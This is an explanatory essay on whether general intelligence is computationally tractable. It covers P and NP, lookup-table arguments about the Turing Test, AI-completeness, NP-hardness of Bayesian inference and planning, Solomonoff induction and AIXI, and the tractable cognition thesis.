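# Whether General Intelligence Is Computationally Tractable

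## What it means to ask whether general intelligence is tractable

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem, and how fast these requirements grow as the problem gets bigger. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have used it to distinguish tractable problems, which computers can solve at realistic sizes, from intractable ones, which would overwhelm any computer anyone could build. Researchers disagree about whether human-level general intelligence is tractable. Some point out that certain ideals of perfect reasoning are intractable. Some cognitive scientists argue that human thinking must be tractable because brains do it. One group claims to have proved that nobody can feasibly train a human-like machine from data, while its critics think that no theorem so far poses any obstacle to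 machine intelligence. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "hard" to mean different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### Problems, sizes and classes

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions with the same form. "Is 1,591 prime?" is one instance of the problem "Given a whole number, is it prime?" Theorists call a problem a decision problem when every answer is yes or no. The input size, written n, measures the length of an instance, such as the number of digits in a whole number or cities in a traveling salesman problem. Cristopher Moore, a complexity theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains it in Brain Inspired's *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026) as the size of the email needed to send someone the instance.

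An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size n never exceeds some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a constant factor with each unit added to n, as 2^n does. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps needs only a million, but one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years. Faster hardware barely helps the exponential algorithm. Doubling the machine's speed lets it handle n = 101 instead of 100 in the same time, while the cubic algorithm goes from 100 to about 126.

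Theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time algorithm solves it. This convention is slightly odd, because a problem that is tractable in this sense may still take too long to solve in practice. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be faster in practice than one taking n^10,000 steps, and that many growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. He defends the convention partly on the empirical grounds that polynomial time has matched efficiency in practice often enough for people to become comfortable equating the two. The classification also doesn't change with details such as the number of memory tapes on the model computer, and a polynomial-time program that calls another polynomial-time program is still polynomial.

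P is the class of decision problems solvable in polynomial time. NP is the class whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time given a certificate, such as a completed Sudoku grid, though finding the certificate may be much harder. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nearly all theorists believe that NP is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which repeated runs can make as small as one likes. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes, and it contains P, NP and BPP.

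Theorists compare problems using reductions. Suppose a fast program turns every Sudoku grid into a timetabling puzzle that has a solution exactly when the grid does. Then anyone with a fast method for timetabling also has one for Sudoku, so timetabling is at least as hard as Sudoku. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The most relevant NP-complete problem here is deciding whether a given mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, the logician Kurt Gödel saw that a machine could try all 2^n strings, and that a method taking only about n or n^2 steps would let machines take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. A polynomial-time method exists if P equals NP; otherwise, no algorithm finds short proofs quickly in every case.

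These labels describe worst-case hardness. Moore explains that a polynomial-time guarantee must hold even for the hardest input an adversary can devise, so calling a problem hard means only that hard instances exist. These may be rare or never come up in practice. His example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm solves it in general, but people who verify software often settle instances of it. Average-case hardness is the stronger claim that efficient algorithms fail on a sizeable share of inputs from some stated distribution. Cryptographers need average-case hardness because a cipher that is secure for only a few keys is useless.

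How hard an instance is also depends on the method used to solve it. Aaronson's example is a logical formula which asserts that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. The satisfiability programs of 2011 instead tried one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, and large families of algorithms provably need that many.

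### Performing, learning and finding

Even with the classes defined, the question "is intelligence tractable?" conflates three tasks: performing, learning and finding. Performing means behaving intelligently, by taking in a situation and producing a suitable response. Learning means acquiring that ability from data. Finding means searching for a design, whether a program or a brain, that has the ability or can acquire it.

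Performing a task, learning to perform it, and finding a system that can do so can easily differ in difficulty. A cipher with its secret key built in takes little computation to run, but if the cipher is good, an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs has no feasible way to learn to predict the next output. Conversely, a student could spend an afternoon writing a program that tries every string of symbols until it finds a valid proof, but running it would take impractically long. Finding a system can also take far longer than the learning it then does. A child learns a language in a few years, but with a brain produced by the much longer search of evolution.

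The mathematician Gil Kalai made a version of this point to Aaronson, who records it in a note. An efficient program that converses like a human might exist even though finding it would take exponential resources. In that case, a computer could simulate a brain using software that humans could never write. Guerzhoy (2026) draws a related distinction in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, which sorts the well-known arguments against language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, computable but intractable, or tractable but not learnable from feasible amounts of data. Further categories cover the arguments that the models cannot represent the ability and that language is not computation at all. Guerzhoy reads a surprising number of the arguments as claims about learnability, including several that sound like claims about what a machine could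 ever do.

So we can conclude little about the other tasks from the fact that one is hard. But anyone who learns or finds a fast program has shown that one exists, so success at learning or finding is evidence about performing. Failure at either is not evidence about performing, and a proof that performing takes little computation would not show an engineer how to obtain such a program.

### Why a finite task has no complexity class

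Complexity classes describe how the resources a problem requires grow with the size of its input, so they don't measure the difficulty of a task with a largest input. Chess on the ordinary board has a large but finite number of positions. In principle, somebody could list the best move for each, and a program that reads from the list would answer within a fixed maximum time. Conversation can be handled the same way. Aaronson supposes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could then hold every possible history of their conversation, with the reply a given person would make after each. A machine reading from it would pass the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a human by exchanging messages, so computability is no obstacle to passing.

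A complete table of conversations would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^1,000, or 10^4000, possible conversations of 1,000 words, and the table needs an entry for each. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, put a rough upper limit of 10^200 bits on the storage capacity of the reachable universe. He found that a memorising machine of that size would run out of memory at about 140 words of English, less than a minute of speech. If the limit were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the machine would still only reach around 800 words.

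Shieber was answering the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that stores his fictional Aunt Bertha's replies to anything an interrogator might type within an hour. Block concluded that good conversation does not prove intelligence. Shieber grants the logical point but adds the condition that the machine must not need storage exponential in the length of the conversation. He argues that any physically possible machine that keeps passing tests of a minute or more almost certainly meets this condition. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes how a lookup table like Block's uses enough memory to cut the computing to a minimum. The memory required is impractical, but because a table could in principle handle any bounded task, asking whether a machine can do such a task at all is the wrong question.

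The remaining question is whether a compact, fast program exists. Aaronson states the pessimistic answer precisely: perhaps any program that passes the Turing Test must use time, memory or program length exponential in the length of the test, so that the giant table is close to the best anyone can do. He sees no compelling evidence for this, and little hope of proving it even if it were true, since nobody can prove the far better-defined conjecture that P differs from NP. He also finds it unclear whether extending the test to arbitrary lengths makes sense, because human conversational capacity is finite. To the extent that it does, he asks whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially. That seems the right attitude, although for a creature with a bounded lifespan the actual number of steps is what ultimately matters, and the growth rate is only a guide to it.

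The lookup table is also a problem for the claim that minds are not computable at all. The physicist Roger Penrose, following the philosopher John Lucas, argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a machine working by fixed formal rules can never establish that its own rules are consistent, whereas human mathematicians can, so no machine can simulate them. Critics reply, in Aaronson's summary, that mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before, and that the theorem does not limit a machine that is also allowed to make mistakes. Penrose answered that a lookup table would be right only by luck and without understanding, which Aaronson regards as abandoning any behavioural test. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI requires software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, but that the brain is a complex system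 and mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to predict them. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this shows at most a practical impossibility with the mathematics now known, and that a machine can reach human level without a perfect model of anything, since human drivers are not perfect either. Neither Penrose's argument nor Landgrebe and Smith's depends on how the required computing resources grow with n, so results about P and NP neither support nor undermine them.

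### Writing general intelligence down as a problem

Placing general intelligence in a complexity class requires stating it as a problem. The statement must specify the input, perhaps everything an agent has seen and heard so far, and a rule for which outputs count as correct. That rule is hard to define when sensible people respond differently to the same situation. The statement must also specify how instances can grow without limit, and whether success means handling every possible input or most of the inputs that occur in the world.

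Guerzhoy admits that "human-level language generation", the phrase his taxonomy is based on, is inherently difficult to formalise. He substitutes language that humans, including experts checking knowledge and reasoning, cannot tell from human language in any context, though he adds that not all sceptics would accept this. Moore, who has a more basic doubt, told Brain Inspired that it is not clear to him that the brain as a whole is solving mathematically well-defined problems, though individual modules might be. Asked whether a fugue is a solution to anything, he replied that it solves problems the composer has chosen, and that mathematicians also make up their own questions.

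The definition of general intelligence can determine whether it counts as tractable. If general intelligence required finding a short proof of any statement that has one, it would be NP-hard, but no human would have it. Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable have, in all experience so far, been at least as hard for people as for computers. Factoring enormous numbers is the standard example, and computers are better at it than people. If general intelligence instead meant passing some fixed exam, a lookup table would make it trivial. The definitions worth arguing about lie between these extremes, and none is universally accepted. The known hardness results for inference and planning apply to precisely stated problems, and whether those problems match anything people do is a separate question.

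The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete. The 1991 Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems such as vision and natural language, whose solution would require human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* tries to define the term mathematically. It posits a "human oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute, and calls a problem AI-complete if the oracle solves it and every other problem the oracle solves can be converted into it in polynomial time. Under this definition, the Turing Test is AI-complete because any such problem can be posed to the test-taker as a question. Chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can't hold enough information to encode all those problems.

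However, the analogy fails because NP is defined by the checking of certificates, without reference to any particular solver, while the set of "AI problems" is defined by what people can do. Proving a task AI-complete therefore shows only that it is as hard as whatever people can do, and how hard that is remains unknown. Polynomial-time conversion also means little for a set of finite human abilities. An earlier definition by Ahn, Blum and colleagues, which Yampolskiy quotes, counts an AI problem as hard when no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find, so it describes the state of the field in a given year.

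Shahaf and Amir's *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (2007) is probably the most careful attempt at such a theory. It proposes a complexity model that Yampolskiy describes as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can consult a person. In the simplest version, the person answers certain kinds of question in constant time. Refinements let the answers take longer, be right only with some probability, or depend on a reward. The model classifies problems by how the work is divided between human and machine. It can also be used to show, for instance, that a solver for speech understanding would also handle written language, since software can convert text to speech. According to a University of Illinois profile, Amir was motivated by his view that researchers had missed the computational core that hard AI problems share, because they cut the problems into pieces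 and solved the pieces in isolation. The model provides a way to compare tasks with each other, but it treats the person as a black box. It therefore doesn't show how much computation a machine would need to replace the person, which is the central question about tractability. Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, observe that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem feels, and that is the safest way to read it.

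### Three readings of a threshold

The term "solvability threshold" is similarly loose when applied to general intelligence. It could mean the boundary between problems that can be solved in polynomial time and problems that require exponential time. More hardware can't move a problem across that boundary, because whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a property of the problem itself.

More often, at least in discussions of progress, people mean a threshold of operations or data below which nobody can build a generally intelligent system and above which somebody can. Such a threshold is compatible with either answer about complexity classes. A task in P is tractable by definition, but if it needs 10^40 steps at the relevant size, nobody can carry it out. An NP-hard problem may still be manageable at the sizes that matter.

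The remaining possibility is a sharp change in typical difficulty, which complexity theorists and physicists have studied in the satisfiability problem. The problem is to assign true or false to a set of variables so that they meet a list of constraints, each of the form "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Moore explains that when the constraints are random and there are few per variable, solutions are plentiful and easy to find, and small changes lead from one to another. As constraints are added, the solutions break up into separate clusters, and moving between clusters means violating many constraints on the way. With still more constraints, solutions exist but theorists believe that finding them takes exponential time. Past a critical ratio of constraints to variables, there are no solutions. Moore compares the change to water freezing. The problem is NP-complete throughout, so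 one can't tell from its complexity class where typical instances become hard. It is not obvious what would correspond to that ratio for general intelligence, and anyone who claims a similar threshold needs to explain what does.

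## The case that ideal general reasoning is intractable

Philosophers and computer scientists have defined several ideals of general reasoning. An ideal reasoner might keep all its beliefs consistent, give every claim the probability that the evidence supports, find a plan whenever one exists, or learn any pattern that a computer could generate. Theorists have shown that meeting any of these ideals in its fully general form is NP-hard or worse, and that some are uncomputable. Pessimists conclude that no brain or machine can be generally intelligent in the full sense, and that faster hardware won't change that.

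### The combinatorial explosion and the relevance problem

James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, made an early version of the argument in a survey of artificial intelligence requested by Britain's Science Research Council. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) singled out researchers' failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Suppose a program stores a set of facts and has to find a group of them that together settle a question. With 20 facts there are about a million possible groups, and with 100 facts about 10^30.

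Lighthill's main example was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to give computers general proof procedures from mathematical logic, but the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled any gain from faster machines. The programs that worked relied on heuristics, by which Lighthill meant stored knowledge that people had gained from solving the same kind of problem. One success, DENDRAL, used a great deal of detailed chemistry to infer molecular structures from mass spectrometer readings. Lighthill considered this dependence on human knowledge a serious setback for the more extreme hopes about AI. His report caused a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted for almost a decade.

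In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. A more basic weakness is that counting the possibilities doesn't show that a problem is hard. There are about 10^158 ways to order a hundred names, yet a computer can alphabetise them with fewer than a thousand comparisons, because it never looks at most of the orderings. The combinatorial explosion rules out programs that try every possibility, but Lighthill had no proof that it rules out all programs. He also thought machine recognition of handwritten characters looked completely out of reach, but machines have been reading handwriting for decades.

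The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Fodor had helped found the theory that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head. He expected the theory to explain specialised mental faculties but not the "central system", which combines information from the senses, deliberates and plans. Wilson, in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, describes the difficulty as a tension between computation, which is local, and thought, which is global. A computer manipulates a few symbols at a time, but almost any belief can matter to any decision. So it seems a machine would have to examine everything it knows to find what is relevant, whereas people usually find it in seconds.

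Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, distinguish this relevance problem from another of Fodor's arguments in the book, which they call the globality argument. Fodor observed that the thought "no wind tomorrow" complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. The symbol for the thought has the same form in both cases, so he concluded that a process sensitive only to the form of symbols couldn't register the difference. Ludwig and Schneider reply that a fixed property can have different effects in different settings. In an example they borrow from Fodor, adding "John loves Mary" to a text always adds three words, but whether the total becomes odd or even depends on the rest of the text. That reply seems right, and it answers the argument that computation couldn't register such differences even in principle. It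 doesn't solve the relevance problem, which Ludwig and Schneider regard as an empirical puzzle about how long the computation would take.

How long it takes to find the relevant beliefs depends on what relevance involves. Looking at each belief once takes time proportional to the number of beliefs, which is polynomial. The time explodes only if the importance of one belief depends on which others accompany it, so that the thinker must consider combinations. Fodor had something like this in mind, since his main concern was abduction, or inference to the best explanation, in which a thinker judges hypotheses against everything else they believe. Guerzhoy therefore classes Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level language may be intractable. The claim is only that it "may" be because, although the general problem is intractable, Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly.

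In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor attacks a claim Pinker never made, that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine. This objection matters more to psychology than to tractability, which doesn't depend on such details of a computer's design.

### Theorems about inference and planning

For precisely stated problems, theorists have since proved much of what Lighthill and Fodor suspected. The table lists the central results. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

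| Problem | What is given | What is asked | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | A formula that joins true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not" | Does any assignment of values make the formula true? | NP-complete |
| Exact Bayesian inference | A network of variables with probabilities | What is the probability of a given outcome? | NP-hard |
| Approximate Bayesian inference | The same, plus some observed values | What is that probability, to within a fixed error below one half? | NP-hard |
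| Propositional planning | A starting situation, a goal, and actions with preconditions and effects, all in true/false facts | Does any sequence of actions reach the goal? | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning under partial observation, limited steps | A list of states, actions with chancy effects, unreliable observations, and rewards | Can any policy earn more than a given average reward? | PSPACE-complete |
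| Planning under partial observation, unlimited steps | The same | The same | Undecidable |

Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete by showing how to turn any program that checks proposed solutions into a formula. The variables represent the contents of the machine's memory at each step, and the formula is true only if each step follows from the one before. Satisfiability is the natural formal version of asking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Someone with opinions on 200 yes-or-no matters, linked by "if" and "unless" statements, would have about 10^60 combinations to check by brute force.

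Most reasoning involves uncertainty, which researchers often represent with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A doctor's network might have arrows from diseases to symptoms, and inference would mean working backwards from the symptoms to the probability of each disease. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby extended the result to approximate inference in 1993.

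### Turning a formula into a Bayesian network

A reduction from satisfiability shows why inference is hard, and a small example is enough to work through by hand. Take a formula with three variables, x, y and z, and three clauses that must all hold:

1. x is true, or y is true, or z is true.
2. x is false, or y is true, or z is false.
3. x is true, or y is false, or z is false.

In the network, x, y and z are independent variables, each true with probability 1/2. Each clause has its own variable, with arrows from x, y and z and a table that makes it true with probability 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. Another variable is true exactly when clauses 1 and 2 both hold. A final variable, S, is true exactly when that variable and clause 3 are both true, so S is true exactly when x, y and z satisfy the whole formula.

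To find the probability of S, we can check the three coins' eight equally likely outcomes. Clause 1 fails only when all three variables are false. Clause 2 fails only when x and z are true and y is false. Clause 3 fails only when x is false and y and z are true. The other five outcomes satisfy the formula, so the probability of S is 5/8. Since this is above zero, the formula has a solution. If the formula had no solution, every outcome would violate at least one clause and the probability would be zero.

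The same construction works for a formula of any size. With n variables and m clauses of three parts each, the network has n + 2m − 1 variables (eight in the example), and no table needs more than eight rows. The network is therefore quick to build, so a fast method for computing the probability of S would also give a fast method for deciding satisfiability. Multiplying the probability by 2^n gives the number of solutions (5/8 × 8 = 5 in the example). Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, which theorists believe is harder than deciding whether any exist.

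A rough estimate of the probability of S would not show whether the formula has a solution. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the probability is 2^−100, so an estimate of zero is almost exact but leads to the wrong conclusion. An observation, however, can magnify a tiny probability enough for a rough estimate to reveal whether a solution exists. Suppose an independent variable W is true with probability 2^(−2n), which is 1/64 in the three-variable example, and a variable E is true when S or W is true. If E is observed to be true and the formula has no solution, the probability of S is 0, because only W can have made E true. If the formula has at least one solution, the probability is at least 1/(1 + 2^−n), and in the example it is about 0.99. An estimate that was off by as much as 0.4 would still distinguish the two cases, so even very crude inference is NP-hard once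 there are observations to take into account.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a Princeton explainer, asks whether it is too strict to require a reasoner to compute probabilities, since it could instead draw random samples of what might be true given the evidence. Under standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. In the network above, however, sampling doesn't help in the worst case. If the formula has a solution, a program that sampled correctly given E would nearly always produce one, so it would also solve satisfiability.

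### Why planning is harder still

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that propositional planning is PSPACE-complete, even though the planner knows exactly how the world works. Planning is this hard because a plan can be too long to check in polynomial time. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving n disks from one peg to another takes 2^n − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 disks. Bylander also found that planning takes polynomial time only under severe restrictions on the permitted actions and goals.

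*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that planning with actions that have uncertain effects is in P if the agent always knows the current state of the world. However, the running time is polynomial in the number of states, and n true-or-false facts give 2^n states. If the agent gets only unreliable clues about the current state, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. According to Leike and Hutter, this holds even if the agent's actions gather information without changing the hidden state, as when a doctor orders tests before making a diagnosis. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, and would remain so even if P equalled NP.

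### Solomonoff induction

So far, the reasoner has started with a correct model of the world, whereas a general intelligence would have to learn one. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for doing this. Imagine feeding random bits, each the result of a fair coin flip, to a universal computer as its program. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. As any particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^−|p|, the definition is

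M(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Shorter programs get more weight, so simpler explanations count for more. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 30-bit program about a billionth. To predict the next bit after x, the method compares M(x followed by 1) with M(x followed by 0). In theory, this works very well. Suppose a computable process generates the data, and a predictor who knows that process makes E errors. Leike and Hutter report that Solomonoff's method then makes at most E errors plus a term of order √E.

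M, however, is uncomputable. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can identify them all. One can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each that prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. There is also an argument that no computable method could match Solomonoff's guarantee. If a program predicted that well, someone could write another program that runs it and always prints the bit it considers less likely. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor ought to learn it, yet the predictor would favour the wrong bit at every step.

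*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction (2022)* concludes that nobody can use Solomonoff prediction for inference or decisions, which seems to undermine its role as a foundation for AI. Solomonoff was untroubled and regarded it as a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. But approximation normally means getting an answer to within a requested error, and nobody can do that with M.

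### AIXI and its bounded version

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) extends Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. Hutter argues that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but not AI as a whole, because nobody has properly defined what it means to do some tasks well, such as driving a car. He offers an agent called AIXI as a definition of the whole problem. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward from an unknown environment. It considers every program that could be generating its experiences, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. Hutter claims that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

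AIXI is optimal only because the theory ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key. The rule for decrypting it, "factor the key and use the factors", takes very few bits to state, so AIXI could learn it from very little experience. Applying the rule means factoring an enormous number, which AIXI can do because it has unlimited computing time, but which is impractical for any real computer.

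Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable AIXI is. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it gets arbitrarily close to the right one, even though nobody knows when that will be. They consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because ordinary computers can't even approximate anything beyond it. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI as originally defined is not, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and detecting an exact tie is harder than finding out which of two unequal values is larger. Second, the original definition for an unlimited future counts only rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter make the agent limit computable by allowing slightly suboptimal actions and counting all the rewards it receives.

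Leike and Hutter's proof that no version of AIXI is computable resembles the argument against computable predictors. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's choices. Then a computable environment could run that program, give no reward while the agent acts as predicted, and reward it forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost nothing from acting as predicted, but it would still give some fixed weight to the possibility that deviating pays. It would therefore deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program predicts it correctly. The difficulty comes from having to allow for every possible environment. Leike and Hutter show that a program can compute near-optimal actions if the agent knows the environment's computable probabilities and how much to discount later rewards.

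Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, go through every string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs, stopping any that exceed t steps.
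4. Take the action recommended by the program that claims the highest reward, observe the result, and repeat from step 3.

By Hutter's measure, AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any agent within the limits that has a short enough proof of this kind. Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and t is a million steps, a single action takes around 10^36 steps. A supercomputer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Each additional bit in l doubles the time. If l is one kilobyte, still tiny for a program, there are about 10^2466 candidates. Searching for the proofs takes far longer than a single cycle, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even if proofs were limited to 200 bits, which is implausibly short, the search would take roughly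 6 × 10^64 steps before the first action.

Hutter's earlier technical report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, describes the universal system as slower by a factor of 2^l than one built for a particular environment. Hutter thought this factor would almost certainly be very difficult to remove without giving up universality. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl (2018)* proposes a variant that drops the time limit on individual candidates, which lets the agent try more programs before it has to act. The variant must still simulate its environment many times at every step.

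### What the theorems imply about real intelligence

The theorems show that no feasible method can reason perfectly about everything, assuming P differs from NP, and that no computable method can learn as well as Solomonoff's ideal. This is a serious objection to the view that sufficiently advanced AI will be a perfect reasoner. But the hardness results apply to the worst case, so they don't determine how well a program can do if it is sometimes wrong or faces only certain kinds of problem.

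People don't meet these standards either. Nobody can reliably spot an inconsistency among 200 interlinked beliefs, and many people hold contradictory beliefs for years. Hutter remarks that AIXItl, like a person, proposes actions and estimates their consequences, but is much slower because it must prove its estimates and finds the proofs by blind search. People skip the proofs and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. The need for proofs is also a reason to doubt that AIXItl would match a human even with unlimited time. Hutter claims that it would, given a suitable program that outperforms humans, but his theorem covers only agents with provable reward estimates, and nobody has such a proof for a brain.

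The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar criticism in *On Fodor's Problem*, arguing that Fodor made human thought look more mysterious than it is by comparing it to science. Scientists work together over years or centuries and keep written records, whereas an individual thinks alone for seconds or minutes, often without external aids. There is no reason to suppose that unaided thought can do what science does. If people find only some of their relevant beliefs, and occasionally miss an important one, an explanation of human thought doesn't need an algorithm that finds them all.

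So the pessimistic argument can't show that machines will fall short of people. If "general intelligence in the full sense" means meeting these ideals, then humans lack it, and machines might still match the abilities humans do have. If the phrase means what humans have, the theorems don't apply without a further argument that humans can solve one of these hard problems in general.

Uncomputability is less restrictive than it sounds for agents with finite lifetimes. Leike and Hutter point out that for any fixed lifetime, AIXI's best policy is a finite object, so some program contains it. Their uncomputability result for finite lifetimes concerns a single method that must produce the best policy for any given lifetime. The program for a fixed lifetime need not be practical, as with the lookup table for conversation.

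Not every formal ideal of reasoning is intractable. One could define the ideal as the best performance that any program can achieve on a given machine within a given time. Some program meets that standard by definition, although finding it might be extremely hard. The ideals in the theorems are out of reach because they ignore the computation that thinking takes or allow for every possible world, and it isn't obvious that a definition of intelligence must do either. Leike and Hutter's perverse environment, which rewards an agent only for departing from its predicted behaviour, would defeat any person whose choices a program could predict, but that is hardly a reason to call the person unintelligent.

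## The case that human cognition must be tractable

People understand sentences, recognise faces and decide what to do next within seconds, using brains of limited size. Many cognitive scientists infer that whatever a mind computes must be feasible to compute, a claim known as the tractable cognition thesis. Under this thesis, a psychological theory is wrong or incomplete if it implies that people routinely solve an intractable problem.

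The thesis applies to what psychologists call computational-level theories. Such a theory describes a mental ability as a function, a rule that pairs each input (what someone perceives or believes) with an output (what they conclude or do), without specifying how the brain gets from one to the other. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, the thesis's most persistent advocate, observes in a talk abstract for the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014) that data alone don't determine which of these theories is right, so researchers can benefit from theoretical constraints.

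### From bounded rationality to a formal thesis

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued from the 1950s on that theories of human decisions must fit within the time and memory people have. In the 1980s, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar argument about theories of rational belief. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater later wrote that expecting people to be rational on intractable tasks is like expecting them to breathe under water without gills.

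In 2001, Marcello Frixione made this an explicit claim about complexity by proposing that all the functions minds compute are computable in polynomial time. In her 2003 doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij named his proposal the P-Cognition thesis and defended a looser version. She published an article called *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* in 2008.

Many theories conflict with the thesis. A table in slides by van Rooij (2018) lists reportedly intractable theories of belief revision, categorisation, decision-making, language learning, planning and vision. Researchers have responded differently to such results. Oaksford and Chater concluded that psychologists should give up logic-based theories of everyday reasoning, because checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Hector Levesque thought logic needed adjusting. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt kept their intractable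 theory and supposed that the mind only approximates the function it specifies. Van Rooij sides with Levesque, arguing that if the general problem is infeasible, people must be solving some restricted version of it, and psychologists should find out which. She adds that Bayesian inference, which Oaksford and Chater adopted instead of logic, is just as intractable in general.

It is hard to think of an experiment that would refute the thesis. When people seem to perform an intractable task with ease, van Rooij replies that the researcher has either modelled the task wrongly or used the wrong criterion for tractability. She does say that if every tractable description of human cognition kept failing, this would count against the wider framework by supporting the idea that thinking isn't computation. The thesis therefore works better as a constraint on theories than as an empirical finding about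 brains.

### Polynomial time or a small parameter

Van Rooij disagrees with Frixione mainly over what should count as tractable. She thinks requiring polynomial time is too strict, because some NP-hard problems are easy whenever one particular feature of the input is small. Her standard example is vertex cover, a problem that can be stated in terms of beliefs.

Suppose someone has 1,000 beliefs, some pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to remove every contradiction by giving up at most 20 beliefs. If we draw a network with a node for each belief and a line between any two that contradict each other, the person must find at most 20 nodes that together touch every line. This problem is called vertex cover, and it is NP-complete. There are about 3 × 10^41 possible sets of 20 nodes, and a supercomputer that checked 10^18 sets a second would need about 10^16 years to try them all.

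A branching method does far better:

1. Pick any belief that still clashes with another.
2. Consider the only two options: give up that belief, or keep it and give up every belief it clashes with.
3. Follow up both options in the same way. Stop with a solution when no clashes are left, and abandon a branch when clashes remain but the 20 removals are used up.

Each choice uses at least one removal, so a branch has at most 20 choices, and there are at most 2^20 branches, about a million. At roughly 1,000 steps per branch, the whole search takes about 10^9 steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Doubling the number of beliefs only doubles the work, but raising the allowance from 20 removals to 100 would multiply it by 2^80.

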